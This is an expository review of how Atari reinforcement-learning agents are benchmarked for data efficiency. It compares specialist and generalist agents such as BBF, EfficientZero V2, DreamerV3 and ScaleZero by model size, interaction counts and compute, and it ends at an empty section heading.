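# Data efficiency of generalist Atari agents: model size against environment interactions

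## What is counted and scored when Atari agents are compared

A generalist Atari agent is a single neural network that plays many of the video games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers use these games to study reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A well-known weakness of this method is that it needs an enormous amount of play. A person can pick up an Atari game in minutes, but according to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), some of the best algorithms of the time needed tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, the equivalent of several weeks of continuous play. Data efficiency means learning from less play. It is hard to tell from published scores whether a bigger network improves data efficiency, and whether it still does when one network has to play all the games,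 partly because papers count and score play differently.

### The games and the agent

Nearly all of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play Atari games through an emulator of the console (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment*). The program receives the screen as an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and returns one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button). The reward is usually the change in the game's score. Atari appealed to researchers because the games were varied and because commercial designers had made them for people, so no AI researcher could have shaped them to suit a favourite method.

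The agent observes the screen and picks an action, and the game returns a reward and a new screen. This repeats until the game ends. The agent's aim is to get the highest total reward. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) caution in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that points are not quite the same as progress, because in some games an agent can circle forever collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would see as the goal.

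What the network learns from this loop varies. A *policy* maps the recent screens to a probability for each action. A *value function* estimates how much reward lies ahead. In its most common form, written Q(s, a), it is the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

after taking action a in situation s, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. An agent with a good Q needs no separate policy, since it can simply take the action with the largest value. A *world model* chooses nothing at all. Given the recent screens and an action, it predicts the next screen and the reward, and a policy can then practise inside those predictions instead of the real game. In Pong, the policy gives the odds of moving the paddle up, the value function gives the points still to be expected, and the world model gives the ball's next position.

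A world model has a prediction error, but only the policy trained inside it has a game score. A model with a low prediction error can still produce a policy that scores poorly. In Pong, for example, most of the screen is background, so a model can predict nearly every pixel correctly and still leave out the ball. Kaiser and colleagues changed their training objective so that the model gained nothing from further improving large areas it already predicted well, and they found this change crucial.

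### Frames, interactions and two hours of play

The console draws 60 frames a second, but agents rarely decide that often. With *frame skipping*, the emulator repeats each chosen action for several frames, normally four. One decision together with the game's response is an *interaction*, also called an environment step. The conversion goes:

- 100,000 interactions × 4 frames = 400,000 frames
- 400,000 frames ÷ 60 per second ≈ 6,667 seconds, or about 1.85 hours

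Atari 100k, the standard test of data efficiency, allows 100,000 interactions per game. The budget goes back to Kaiser and colleagues, who used 102,400 interactions (16 rounds of 6,400), or 114 minutes of play, and later authors rounded the number. The older Atari convention allows 200 million frames per game, which is 50 million interactions (about 926 hours), or 500 times the Atari 100k budget.

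Atari 100k has 26 games. Its designers kept only those in which either their own method or Rainbow, a strong algorithm of the time, had done better than random play within 100,000 interactions, or two hours of play. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) later ran their agent on 29 games outside the set and found them significantly harder, so a good result on Atari 100k doesn't show that an agent is good at Atari games in general.

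Frames and interactions are easy to confuse, and doing so produces a fourfold error. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari* (Kim, 2026) uses "environmental steps" for both the 400,000 frames and the 100,000 decisions. Machado and colleagues recommend counting frames, including skipped ones, because how often an agent decides is a design choice. They also object to the early practice of counting games played. Good players last longer in each game, so the agents that learn fastest would also collect the most data.

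The Atari console has no source of randomness, so the same actions always produce the same game, and an agent can in principle memorise a winning sequence and ignore the screen. The usual remedy is *sticky actions*, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose. The Farama Foundation sets the probability of a repeat at 25% in the current version of the environment. Atari 100k conventionally omits sticky actions.

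### From game points to a single number

Raw points do not compare across games. The common remedy is the *human-normalised score*:

100% × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

For Breakout, Schwarzer and colleagues list 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent that averages 100 points gets (100 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7), or 341%. In Seaquest, where random play earns 68.4 and the human 42,054.7, an agent that averages 1,000 points gets 2.2%. These percentages are relative to the human's score, not the best possible score. A Pong match ends at 21 points and the human scored 14.6, so an agent can get at most 118%. In Boxing, the human scored 12.1, and two search programs that Bellemare and colleagues ran in 2012 both scored 100, or more than 800%.

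The human reference score comes from a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours, as Schwarzer and colleagues note, which is roughly the playing time Atari 100k gives the agent. The tester was therefore a competent newcomer to the game rather than an expert, and "superhuman" in this literature generally means better than that tester on some average. A different person could have set a very different reference. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner who had never played on an Atari 2600 and who scored 156 in Seaquest, against the tester's 42,054.7. The tester and the agent are also less comparable than their similar practice times suggest, because the tester already knew that balls bounce and bullets kill. Some papers don't use a human reference at all. In Kim's results, 100% is the score of another trained program.

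With one percentage per game, somebody still has to combine them. The *mean* and the *median* are familiar. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. Here are three invented agents on eight games, with each agent's scores sorted from worst to best:

| Agent | Human-normalised scores (%) | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
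| A | 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 50, 70, 1400 | **200** | 30 | 30 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100 | 57.5 | **90** | 67.5 |
| C | 60, 60, 70, 80, 80, 100, 110, 120 | 85 | 80 | **82.5** |

Agent A has the highest mean, but only because of a single game. B has the highest median, which does not reflect the three games in which it learned nothing. C has the highest IQM and is the agent most people would choose by eye, though the IQM also ignores half of the results. The ranking of real agents can also depend on the measure. In the results of Schwarzer and colleagues, their agent is ahead of an earlier one called EfficientZero on IQM, 104.5% to 102.0%, but behind it on the median, 91.7% to 111.6%. Their agent beat the human tester in only 12 of the 26 games, so an agent can have an IQM above 100% and still lose to the tester in most games.

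The case for the IQM comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, then checked what a paper would have reported from only a few of those runs. Most papers had used three to five. The medians varied so much that estimating them reliably would have taken 50 to 100 runs, and at least one published ranking was probably wrong. The IQM needs far fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues pool all runs of all games, so five runs on 26 games give 130 results, and they average the middle 65. They report this average with a confidence interval calculated by resampling the runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) follows the same practice because a few outlier runs can inflate an Atari mean, and because the usual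 standard error assumes a symmetric spread that Atari scores don't have.

Large generalist agents are hard to evaluate this way because they cost too much to train repeatedly. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained theirs only once in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. With one result per game, the interquartile mean (IQM) discards entire games rather than unlucky runs, and a confidence interval can't show how much the scores would have changed with a second training run.

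### Four costs that go by the name of data

Suppose a paper reports that an agent learned from 100,000 interactions per game. In the narrow sense, this means its training data contains 100,000 *unique interactions*, or distinct moments of real play, for each game.

Most modern agents store their play and train on it repeatedly. The *update-to-data ratio* (or replay ratio) is the number of training updates per interaction collected. DQN, the deep Q-network that first reached human-level control in a large share of the games, made one update for every four interactions. Schwarzer and colleagues' agent makes eight updates per interaction, or 800,000 on a budget of 100,000 interactions. Agents can also practice inside a world model. Kaiser and colleagues trained their policy on 15.2 million simulated interactions, about 150 for each real one. Both methods take computing time but no extra play,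 which is useful when play is scarce, but two agents with the same interaction budget may have done very different amounts of training.

Then there is play that somebody else paid for. In *online learning* the agent generates its own experience as it trains, and can try out an idea and watch it fail. In *offline learning* it gets a fixed store of recorded play and nothing more. Lee and colleagues trained offline on part of DQN-Replay, a public store of what DQN agents went through while learning, from first fumblings to skilled play. They took 41 games, two training runs per game and 50 million interactions per run, 4.1 billion in all. Their own agent added no interactions during that training, yet the data behind it amount to 100 million interactions per game, a thousand times the Atari 100k budget. (It also went over them repeatedly. Ten million updates, each on 2,048 snippets of four steps,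 works out at about 20 passes through the store.)

Kim's study is a harder case, because the stored data do come to 100,000 interactions per game, but they were recorded by a program that Kim had first trained in the real games for up to about 100 million steps each. The stored data leave out that earlier play but reflect the skill the program gained from it. The right figure is 100,000 when asking how much a world model can learn from a small file of good play, but the earlier play should also be counted when asking how many interactions it takes to train a competent agent from scratch.

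The remaining input to account for is information from outside the game, which a count of interactions leaves out. For instance, Kim's image compressor was tuned with the help of VGG16, a network pretrained for image recognition. Human demonstrations, written instructions and large bodies of text or video are also outside information.

### Size, specialists and generalists

Model size means the number of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of these networks use every parameter for every decision. Others use only a portion of the network for each input, so their *total* parameters (all that must be stored) exceed their *active* ones (those used for a given input). A comparison of sizes should state which count it uses and which part of the agent it covers. Kim, for example, varies the size of the world model but not that of the policy trained inside it. The parameter count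 also doesn't fully describe a network. Schwarzer and colleagues compared two network types, and the better one had fewer parameters at every width.

A *specialist* is an agent whose network trains on one game. A *generalist* is one set of weights that plays many. The distinction gets lost because DQN and its successors were also "general", in the sense that a single algorithm worked across dozens of games. But researchers trained a new network for each of those games, and a network trained on Pong could not play Breakout. Such results show that the learning procedure is general, but not whether one network can learn all the games at once, or whether practice at one game helps or harms another. At 100,000 interactions per game, a generalist on 26 games trains on 2.6 million in total and uses the same parameters for every game, while 26 specialists of the same size would have 26 times as many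 parameters between them.

Whether size saves play can now be put exactly. Let S(P, N) be the score of an agent with P parameters after N interactions per game, with the training method held fixed. Choose a target score s. The quantity of interest is

N\*(P) = the smallest N for which S(P, N) ≥ s,

drawn as a curve against P. If the curve falls, larger networks need less play, and how steeply it falls says how much less.

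Papers seldom report how many interactions a larger network saves. They usually fix the number of interactions, N, and show the score rising with the number of parameters, P, which doesn't reveal how much more play the smaller network would need to catch up. Suppose a small network reaches 40% after 100,000 interactions per game and a large one reaches 60%. If the small network would reach 60% at 400,000 interactions, the larger size has cut the interactions needed by a factor of four. If it would get there at 110,000, the saving is about 9%, and if it levels off at 50%, no amount of extra play would get it to 60%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) gives scores at several budgets from 10 million to 200 million frames, and the improvement with more play differs greatly between games. Breakout rises from 54 points to 175, while Freeway rises only from 32.7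 to 34.0.

Kaiser and colleagues plotted how many interactions rival algorithms needed to match their agent's score, and Schwarzer and colleagues plotted how many were needed to reach an interquartile mean (IQM) of 100%. But those charts compare different algorithms. To show how the number of interactions needed varies with model size, researchers would have to train the same algorithm at several sizes, each for long enough to reach the target score.

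## How little play a specialist needs

The fair comparison for a generalist is with a set of specialists, one per game, each given the same amount of play. Specialists now need far less play than they did when DQN was introduced, so they are much harder to beat on these terms.

### From 78 billion frames to two hours

DQN learned slowly, training on 50 million interactions per game. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports an IQM of only 17% for DQN and 61% for Rainbow after 2.5 million interactions per game. This is 25 times the Atari 100k budget, though some of the games are not in Atari 100k.

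DeepMind's Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human score in all 57 games of the usual full set. Earlier agents had trouble with games like Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to do many things right before earning a first point, so an agent that learns from points has nothing to learn from. Agent57 also gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it learns 32 policies per game that weigh this reward differently. It needed 78 billion frames, or 19.5 billion interactions, to pass the human score in the last game. That is about 41 years of play.

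*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, a reworked version of Agent57 that passed the human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames per game (97.5 million interactions, about 75 days of play). The 200-fold reduction in the title compares each agent's slowest game. Across individual games, the reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. One change was to train all 32 policies on every stretch of play, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that produced it.

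MEME's designers measured how much play their agent needed to reach a target score, whereas Atari 100k compares agents' scores after a fixed amount of play. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that so small a budget pushes researchers towards games where exploration is easy, and probably rules out learning anything useful in the hard ones. Montezuma's Revenge, one of those hard games, is not among the benchmark's 26, so an agent could hold the Atari 100k record and still play it very badly.

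Scores within the small budget rose quickly. Schwarzer and colleagues list an IQM of 18.3% for a version of Rainbow tuned for little data (2019) and 33.7% for SPR (2021), which also trained the network to predict its own internal representation of upcoming screens. SR-SPR (2023), which added periodic resets and many more updates, reached 63.1%, and BBF, Schwarzer and colleagues' own agent, passed 100% the same year. EfficientZero, which plans with a world model, had already passed 100% in 2021. On 55 games with sticky actions, BBF did about as well after two hours of play as DQN did after 256 hours.

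### The parts of BBF

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a Q-learning agent descended from SR-SPR. It has no world model and does no planning, and most of its parts already existed. It is "bigger" because it replaces DQN's small network with a 15-layer residual network in which every layer is four times its normal width. Each block in a residual network adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train.

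BBF makes eight updates per interaction, so it trains on the same few moments repeatedly. This tends to make networks overfit their earliest experience and adapt poorly to what comes later. To counter this, BBF resets its final layers to random values every 40,000 updates and moves the earlier, image-processing layers halfway towards random values, whereas SR-SPR moved those only 20% of the way. The resets occur every 5,000 interactions, or about 20 times in a run. BBF keeps the stored play after each reset, so the network can relearn from a broader sample of the game than it had before.

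After each reset, two settings change on a schedule. The first is how many real rewards go into the number that the network trains towards. With *n-step returns*, the target for an action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

where the first n terms are rewards from the stored play and the last is the network's own estimate of everything after that. Just after a reset the network's estimate is nearly worthless, so it helps to have many real rewards. But an older and worse policy chose the actions that led to those rewards, so a large n also teaches the network what the game is worth to a bad player. BBF starts with n = 10 and shrinks it to 3 over the first 10,000 updates, a quarter of the time between resets.

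The other scheduled setting is the discount γ, which rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period. A reward 100 interactions ahead, just under seven seconds of play, counts for 5% of its value at 0.97 and 74% at 0.997. The network therefore first learns which actions bring immediate rewards, then which bring later ones.

Schwarzer and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, with 15 runs per game. Removing the resets, the self-prediction task, the weight decay (a steady pull of all parameters towards zero) or either schedule lowered the score. Holding n at either 3 or 10 was worse than using the schedule. They repeated the test on 29 games outside Atari 100k, where the parts generally helped even more. This is reassuring, since they had developed the agent on the 26 benchmark games and might have tuned it to them. The agent had also inherited random noise in the network's weights, meant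 to encourage exploration, but the noise did not improve the score and made each pass through the network take 2.5 times as much computation.

BBF's scores still vary widely between games, from about 1,280% of the human score in Breakout to 2.8% in Seaquest and practically nothing in Private Eye.

### Why a wider network alone does worse

In the experiment most relevant to model size, Schwarzer and colleagues varied the network's width, at two updates per interaction. BBF improved as the network widened to four times the normal width, and did about equally well at eight times. They chose four times because it took less computation. SR-SPR, given the same networks, did best at one to two times the normal width, and its performance fell sharply at greater widths.

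In both agents, the larger networks had lower training error than the small ones, meaning that their estimates came closer to their targets, but the lower error led to a higher game score only in BBF. The likely explanation is overfitting. A Q-learning agent starts with little real information and makes its training targets partly from its own estimates. A larger network can fit those targets more closely, including their errors.

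Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe one way the targets go wrong. Suppose an agent moves left and scores a point. The update raises the value of moving left on that screen. The next screen looks almost the same, so the value of moving left rises there too. The target for the first screen includes the highest value on the next one, which is now the value of moving left, and so the target rises again. If the agent replayed this one memory forever, the value would climb towards

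r + γr + γ²r + … = r ÷ (1 − γ)

and with γ = 0.997 a single point would look like 333 points. Chen and colleagues recorded the pattern in the game Alien, where a rule that breaks the loop clearly improved the score. In Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout the rule made little difference or was slightly harmful, so this can't be the whole story.

It is also unclear which of BBF's parts allow the network to grow. Removing one part at full width can show that the part matters, but not whether its importance depends on width. Testing that would require measuring performance across the full range of widths with each part removed in turn. The best candidate is probably the target network, a slowly changing copy of the main network that supplies the estimates in the training targets. It helped the small SR-SPR somewhat, and Schwarzer and colleagues found it critical once they enlarged the network.

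Even with the full recipe, BBF scored lower when its network was made much wider. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) increased it from 4 to 20 times the normal width, or from about 39 million parameters to 210 million, and the IQM fell from 84% to 72%. They then trained five separate networks of the original size, 195 million parameters in total, and averaged their value estimates. This raised the IQM to 96% and beat the ordinary BBF in 15 of the 26 games. They used five runs per game and two updates per interaction.

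So at this budget the same number of extra parameters can help or hurt, depending on how they are arranged. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not retune the resets or the weight decay for the wider network, so it might do better with different settings. The ensemble's gain probably comes less from its size than from averaging, which cancels some of the errors in the individual estimates. Chen and colleagues also train an ensemble, and in most of the four games they tested, the score kept improving as they increased the number of networks from 2 to 16.

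More updates do not always help either. BBF's average score across all the games rises with the update-to-data ratio. But when Chen and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight updates per interaction with their own agent, it kept improving at Bank Heist up to eight, did well at Alien and Amidar with around four, and did best at Breakout with few.

### DreamerV3 and the claim that larger models need less play

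The best-known claim that larger models need fewer interactions concerns DreamerV3, a different kind of agent that learns a world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined play, in stretches of 16 steps. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran it with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, and reported that larger models scored higher and needed less interaction to solve a task.

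Hafner and colleagues compared six model sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, but not on Atari. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, and one task from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes. Each agent learned a single task. The experiment is close to what one would want for Atari because it follows the same algorithm at several sizes throughout training, but two environments are not much to generalise from.

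World models may benefit more from added size than Q-networks do. They train mostly on actual screens and rewards, so their targets, unlike a Q-network's, don't depend on their own estimates of future reward. Schwarzer and colleagues made a similar point about an earlier report of the DreamerV3 results. They said the gains came from enlarging a model with supervised training objectives, and that it was unclear whether value-based agents with little data would see the same gains.

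DreamerV3 is well behind on Atari 100k, with an IQM of about 50%. With more play, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* reports an IQM of 146% for DreamerV3 after 2.5 million interactions per game, more than twice Rainbow's.

### The best specialists of 2025 and 2026

Most agents near the top of Atari 100k either plan with a world model while they play or don't use one. EfficientZero, one of the planners, tries out possible continuations in its learned model before each move, using a tree search like those in chess and Go programs. Its policy network learns to imitate the outcome of the search.

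*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a successor whose search needs less computation. The policy proposes candidate actions, the model simulates what would follow, and the search repeatedly drops the worse candidates and uses its remaining simulations on the better ones. The agent also uses the search to replace outdated rewards in old play, which BBF handles by shrinking n. EfficientZero V2 returns to a stored moment, lets the current policy play on from there inside the model, and averages the resulting estimates. These estimates are unreliable while the model is still poor, so the agent uses ordinary n-step returns early in training and for fresh data.

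EfficientZero V2 has a stated mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%, both higher than BBF's. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. Its published results include no IQM, but averaging the middle 14 of the 26 printed game scores gives a rough figure of about 130%, against 114% for BBF by the same method. (BBF's official 104.5% is lower because it pools single runs rather than game averages.) All of these numbers need some caution, because the mean of EfficientZero V2's printed scores is 268%, not the stated 242.8%.

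Among agents that don't search, Chen and colleagues' agent has the highest reported IQM, at 107.0%. Its lead over BBF is too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and *MINT* (2026), using the 50 runs per game that BBF's developers released, puts BBF at 103.4% rather than 104.5%. Chen and colleagues' agent beats the human in 14 games, compared with 12 for BBF, but its mean is clearly lower than BBF's.

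World-model agents that don't search have nearly caught up with those that do. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended Simulus, an existing world-model agent, so that its model also predicts *events*, the places on the screen where something changes. This makes the model less likely to miss something like the ball in Pong. The IQM rose from 91.3% to 100.4%, and the score in Breakout rose from 153 points to 237. Peng and colleagues call this the first superhuman IQM for a model-based agent, but that is true only because they exclude agents that search, such as EfficientZero.

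The table compares these agents with three older single-game world models. STORM predicts a compressed version of the game with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates whole screens with a diffusion model, as image generators do. The figures for EfficientZero and BBF come from Schwarzer and colleagues, and those for STORM, DIAMOND and DreamerV3 come from Chen and colleagues.

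| Agent | World model | Searches while playing | Mean (%) | Median (%) | IQM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | yes | yes | 242.8 | 128.6 | not given |
| Chen and colleagues' ensemble | no | no | 179.9 | 104.5 | 107.0 |
| BBF | no | no | 224.7 | 91.7 | 104.5 |
| EfficientZero | yes | yes | 194.5 | 111.6 | 102.0 |
| Simulus with events | yes | no | 181.8 | 77.3 | 100.4 |
| DIAMOND | yes | no | 145.9 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
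| STORM | yes | no | 126.6 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| DreamerV3 | yes | no | 112.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

### What the low interaction counts cost in computation

All of these agents use extra computation to reduce the play they need, but the amount varies widely. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF takes ten hours on half of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), or five GPU-hours per game. EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on four GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, plus about 512 processor cores. IRIS, an early transformer world model with an IQM of 50.1%, uses half an A100 for a week, or 84 GPU-hours. The extra computation for a world model is therefore hard to justify unless it also improves the score.

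*EfficientZero V2* reports an agent with fewer parameters and fewer updates per interaction than BBF, and fewer simulations than the original EfficientZero. But an agent that searches still needs extra computation after training, because it runs its model many times for every move. BBF needs one pass through its network per move, and DreamerV3 also picks its actions without looking ahead.

Enlarging BBF also takes much more compute. The widened version that Feigenbaum and colleagues tested used 14 times the GPU-hours of ordinary BBF and played worse. Their ensemble used 8 times as many, partly because each of its five networks computes its targets using all five, which takes 25 passes instead of BBF's one.

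A generalist on the 26 games can be compared with 26 separate BBF agents, one per game. Together, these agents have about a billion parameters and use 2.6 million interactions and about 130 GPU-hours for one run of each game. They reach an IQM of about 104%. A generalist has to match that score with the same total amount of play and a single set of weights.

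## Training one network on many games through live play

A network trained on many games might need less play in each, because something it learns in one game, such as how balls bounce, may help in another. But sharing one network across games often causes *negative transfer*, where training on some games makes the network worse at others. Three generalists from 2025 and 2026 score roughly as well as specialists built the same way, but still score far below the best specialists.

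### How games interfere with each other

For each game, training computes a *loss*, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and a *gradient*, which lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. An update moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. When games share a network, the update moves against the sum of their gradients, and the network can perform badly on some games as a result.

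One reason is that games award very different numbers of points. The human tester scored 30.5 in Breakout and 35,829 in Crazy Climber. If a network's value estimates were about this large and 10% too low in both games, they would be off by about 3 points in Breakout and 3,600 in Crazy Climber. With the usual squared-error loss, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so Crazy Climber's gradient on the shared parameters would be roughly a thousand times as large. DQN limited every reward to between −1 and 1. This narrows the gap, but games with frequent rewards still have larger totals, and the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

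Gradients can also point in opposing directions. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between two games' gradients, and call it *gradient conflict* when the cosine is negative. Take a network with only two parameters, where the gradient is (4, 1) for game A and (−1, 1) for game B:

cosine = (4 × (−1) + 1 × 1) ÷ (√17 × √2) ≈ −0.51

The sum of the gradients is (3, 2), so with a step size of 0.01 the parameters change by (−0.03, −0.02). For a step this small, the effect on each loss is approximately:

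- game A: 4 × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.02) = −0.14
- game B: (−1) × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.02) = +0.01

Game A improves and game B gets slightly worse. If B had trained alone, its loss would have fallen by 0.02.

The conflict is harmful here only because A's gradient is almost three times as long as B's. If both gradients had length 1 and the angle between them stayed the same, the shared step would lower both losses by about 0.005. Unequal reward scales therefore make gradient conflict worse, and correcting them can remove much of the harm without changing any gradient's direction. This is less certain with 26 games, because the combined gradients of several games can outweigh the gradient of one.

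Other remedies change the directions of the gradients. PCGrad, for example, removes from each game's gradient the part that points against another game's gradient. In the example above, the losses would then fall by about 0.125 for A and 0.015 for B. But *DaCe-DT* (2026), on learning many robot tasks from recorded data, still lists interference between gradients as a fundamental challenge.

Easy games can dominate training even when the reward scales match. In Pong, the agent soon gets clear feedback on what works, so the network quickly forms features that suit Pong. Seaquest takes much more exploration before the agent encounters good play, and by then the easy games have shaped the network. Most methods also give every game the same number of interactions and updates, including games the agent has already learned.

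Finally, a network can lose *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning from new data. One symptom is a growing share of *dormant* neurons, whose output stays close to zero. Such a neuron receives almost no gradient, so its weights stop changing and it seldom recovers. Specialists lose plasticity too, which is why BBF periodically resets part of its network.

### IMPALA, PopArt and C51

IMPALA, a DeepMind agent from 2018, collects play from many copies of its policy at once and trains a central network on all of it. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that one IMPALA network trained on 57 Atari games had a median of 59.7% of the human score, and that putting all the games on a common scale raised the median to 110%.

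PopArt keeps a running average μ and spread σ of the returns in each game. The network predicts returns relative to these, and its estimate in points is σn + μ, where n is the network's output. This keeps the targets at a similar size in every game. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the final layer so that the estimates in points stay the same. If the output is 0.5 with μ = 10 and σ = 4, the estimate is 12 points. If later play moves μ to 12 and σ to 8, the output has to become 0 to give the same estimate. PopArt makes that change directly, so the network does not have to relearn the estimate.

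The jump from 59.7% to 110% suggests that unequal scales were a large part of the problem, at least when play was plentiful. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these agents needed more than 200 million frames. It puts its own budget of at least 100,000 interactions at about 0.2% of that, which is correct only if the 200 million frames are per game.

Lee and colleagues later trained C51 online on 41 games as a generalist to compare with their offline agent. C51 is a variant of DQN that predicts the probability of each of 51 possible returns instead of a single average. Its median score was 68%, close to the 70% they calculated for IMPALA on the same games and below the scores of single-game specialists.

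This C51 agent was not designed to learn from limited play. It made one update for every 256 interactions, each using 128 stored moments. At that rate, 100,000 interactions in each of the 41 games would allow only about 16,000 updates in total, whereas BBF makes 800,000 on a single game.

### ScaleZero and the collapse in Seaquest

Pu and colleagues wanted a generalist that learns from much less play. They started with UniZero, their earlier specialist, which has a transformer world model and uses tree search to simulate 50 continuations before each move. They trained one UniZero network on eight games. It improved steadily in Pong and Hero, but in Seaquest and Chopper Command its performance improved at first and then collapsed.

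During the collapse, the share of dormant neurons in the transformer jumped, and the values in the network's internal representation of the game grew out of control. The representation also became less varied. Pu and colleagues suggest that conflicting gradients cancel each other, leaving too weak a signal to maintain distinct features for each game. Neurons then go dormant, and the normalisation layers compensate by amplifying the few remaining features.

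These measurements all changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change came first. Poor play could itself have reduced the variety, since an agent that dies early in Seaquest sees fewer kinds of screens.

They tried five changes to the network and its training:

- Adding a learned label for each game sped up early learning in the simpler games but did little to prevent the collapse.
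- A different type of image encoder made no significant difference on the eight games.
- Forcing the internal representation to stay within a fixed range prevented the collapse, but limited the final scores.
- Reweighting the games' gradients to reduce conflict helped in some games only, and made each training step about 40% slower.
- Replacing part of the transformer with a *mixture of experts* helped the most.

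In a mixture of experts, several smaller networks, called experts, replace one large layer, and a *router* decides which of them process each input. The ScaleZero agent passes every input through one shared expert and one of eight specialised experts. An update for Pong therefore leaves most of the experts unchanged, so they can retain some features learned for Seaquest.

Pu and colleagues found that the worst conflict between any two of the eight games was milder with experts than with an ordinary layer. Almost all of the remaining conflict was in the shared expert rather than the other eight experts. Conflict at the output of the image encoder, which all the games share, did not change much. So the experts reduce interference largely by making the games share less of the network.

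Pu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the conflict. Let G be the worst conflict within any single expert. While the router still chooses at random, the limit for K games and M experts (where K is no larger than M) is about

G × (1 − M! ÷ ((M − K)! × Mᴷ))

With eight games and eight experts, the limit is 0.998 × G, which is almost no protection. With 26 games, at least two must use the same expert, so the limit is G. The limit falls only once the router has learned to separate the games. If one game uses a experts, another uses b, and they have U in common, the limit becomes roughly G × U ÷ (a × b). Two games with two experts each and one in common would have a limit of G ÷ 4. In the eight-game experiment, the router did come to use mainly a few experts for each game. But this analysis leaves out the shared expert, where most of the conflict occurred.

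### ScaleZero on 26 games

The main test compares one ScaleZero network with 26 separate UniZero specialists and with one UniZero network shared by all 26 games.

| Agent | Networks | Total parameters | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero specialists | 26 | 1,139 million | 38 | 21 |
| Shared UniZero | 1 | 160 million | 31 | 16 |
| ScaleZero | 1 | 366 million | 39 | 16 |

ScaleZero's mean score recovers everything that UniZero lost through sharing. Pu and colleagues conclude that knowledge passes between the games and helps on balance. But ScaleZero's mean is only one percentage point above the specialists', and an improvement of about three points in Boxing alone would produce that lead. ScaleZero's median is the same as the shared UniZero's, so the experts seem to have helped in some games without improving the typical one.

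Pu and colleagues attribute the low median to a few games that are unusual or hard to explore, such as Private Eye. This explanation is unconvincing because specialists also tend to score almost nothing in Private Eye, and a game near the bottom for both agents can't explain why their medians differ.

ScaleZero has about a third as many parameters as the 26 specialists combined. Its transformer uses about 56 million of its 255 million parameters for each input. The shared UniZero's transformer has 57 million, so the two require similar amounts of computation per input, but ScaleZero can store more. ScaleZero also has a larger image encoder, so the experts may not account for all of the increase in the mean. These generalists have separate output layers for each game.

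Despite its smaller total, ScaleZero took more computation to train than the specialists. It trained for about six days on eight A100 GPUs, or 1,150 GPU-hours. The specialists took seven hours per game on one A100, or 182 GPU-hours for all 26 games.

It is unclear how much ScaleZero played, because Pu and colleagues give a budget of 100,000 to 300,000 steps in one place and 400,000 in another. If the 400,000 steps are frames, they equal the 100,000 interactions of Atari 100k, but if they are interactions, ScaleZero had four times the standard budget. The games also had sticky actions, which Atari 100k normally omits. The comparison with UniZero is still useful because Pu and colleagues ran both agents themselves, but the 39% should not be ranked with Atari 100k results.

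Pu and colleagues also report reaching specialist-level performance with 28.5% fewer interactions, but on 18 simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Their method, Dynamic Parameter Scaling, stops collecting play for a task once its score passes a set threshold. It also freezes what the network has learned and adds small sets of new parameters for the unsolved tasks. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it on Atari, but expect it to help more there because the games differ so much in difficulty. They may be right, but the method reduces interactions only on tasks that pass the threshold. ScaleZero scored below 16% in half of the Atari games, so few games would pass a threshold near the human score.

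### Mixture-of-World Models

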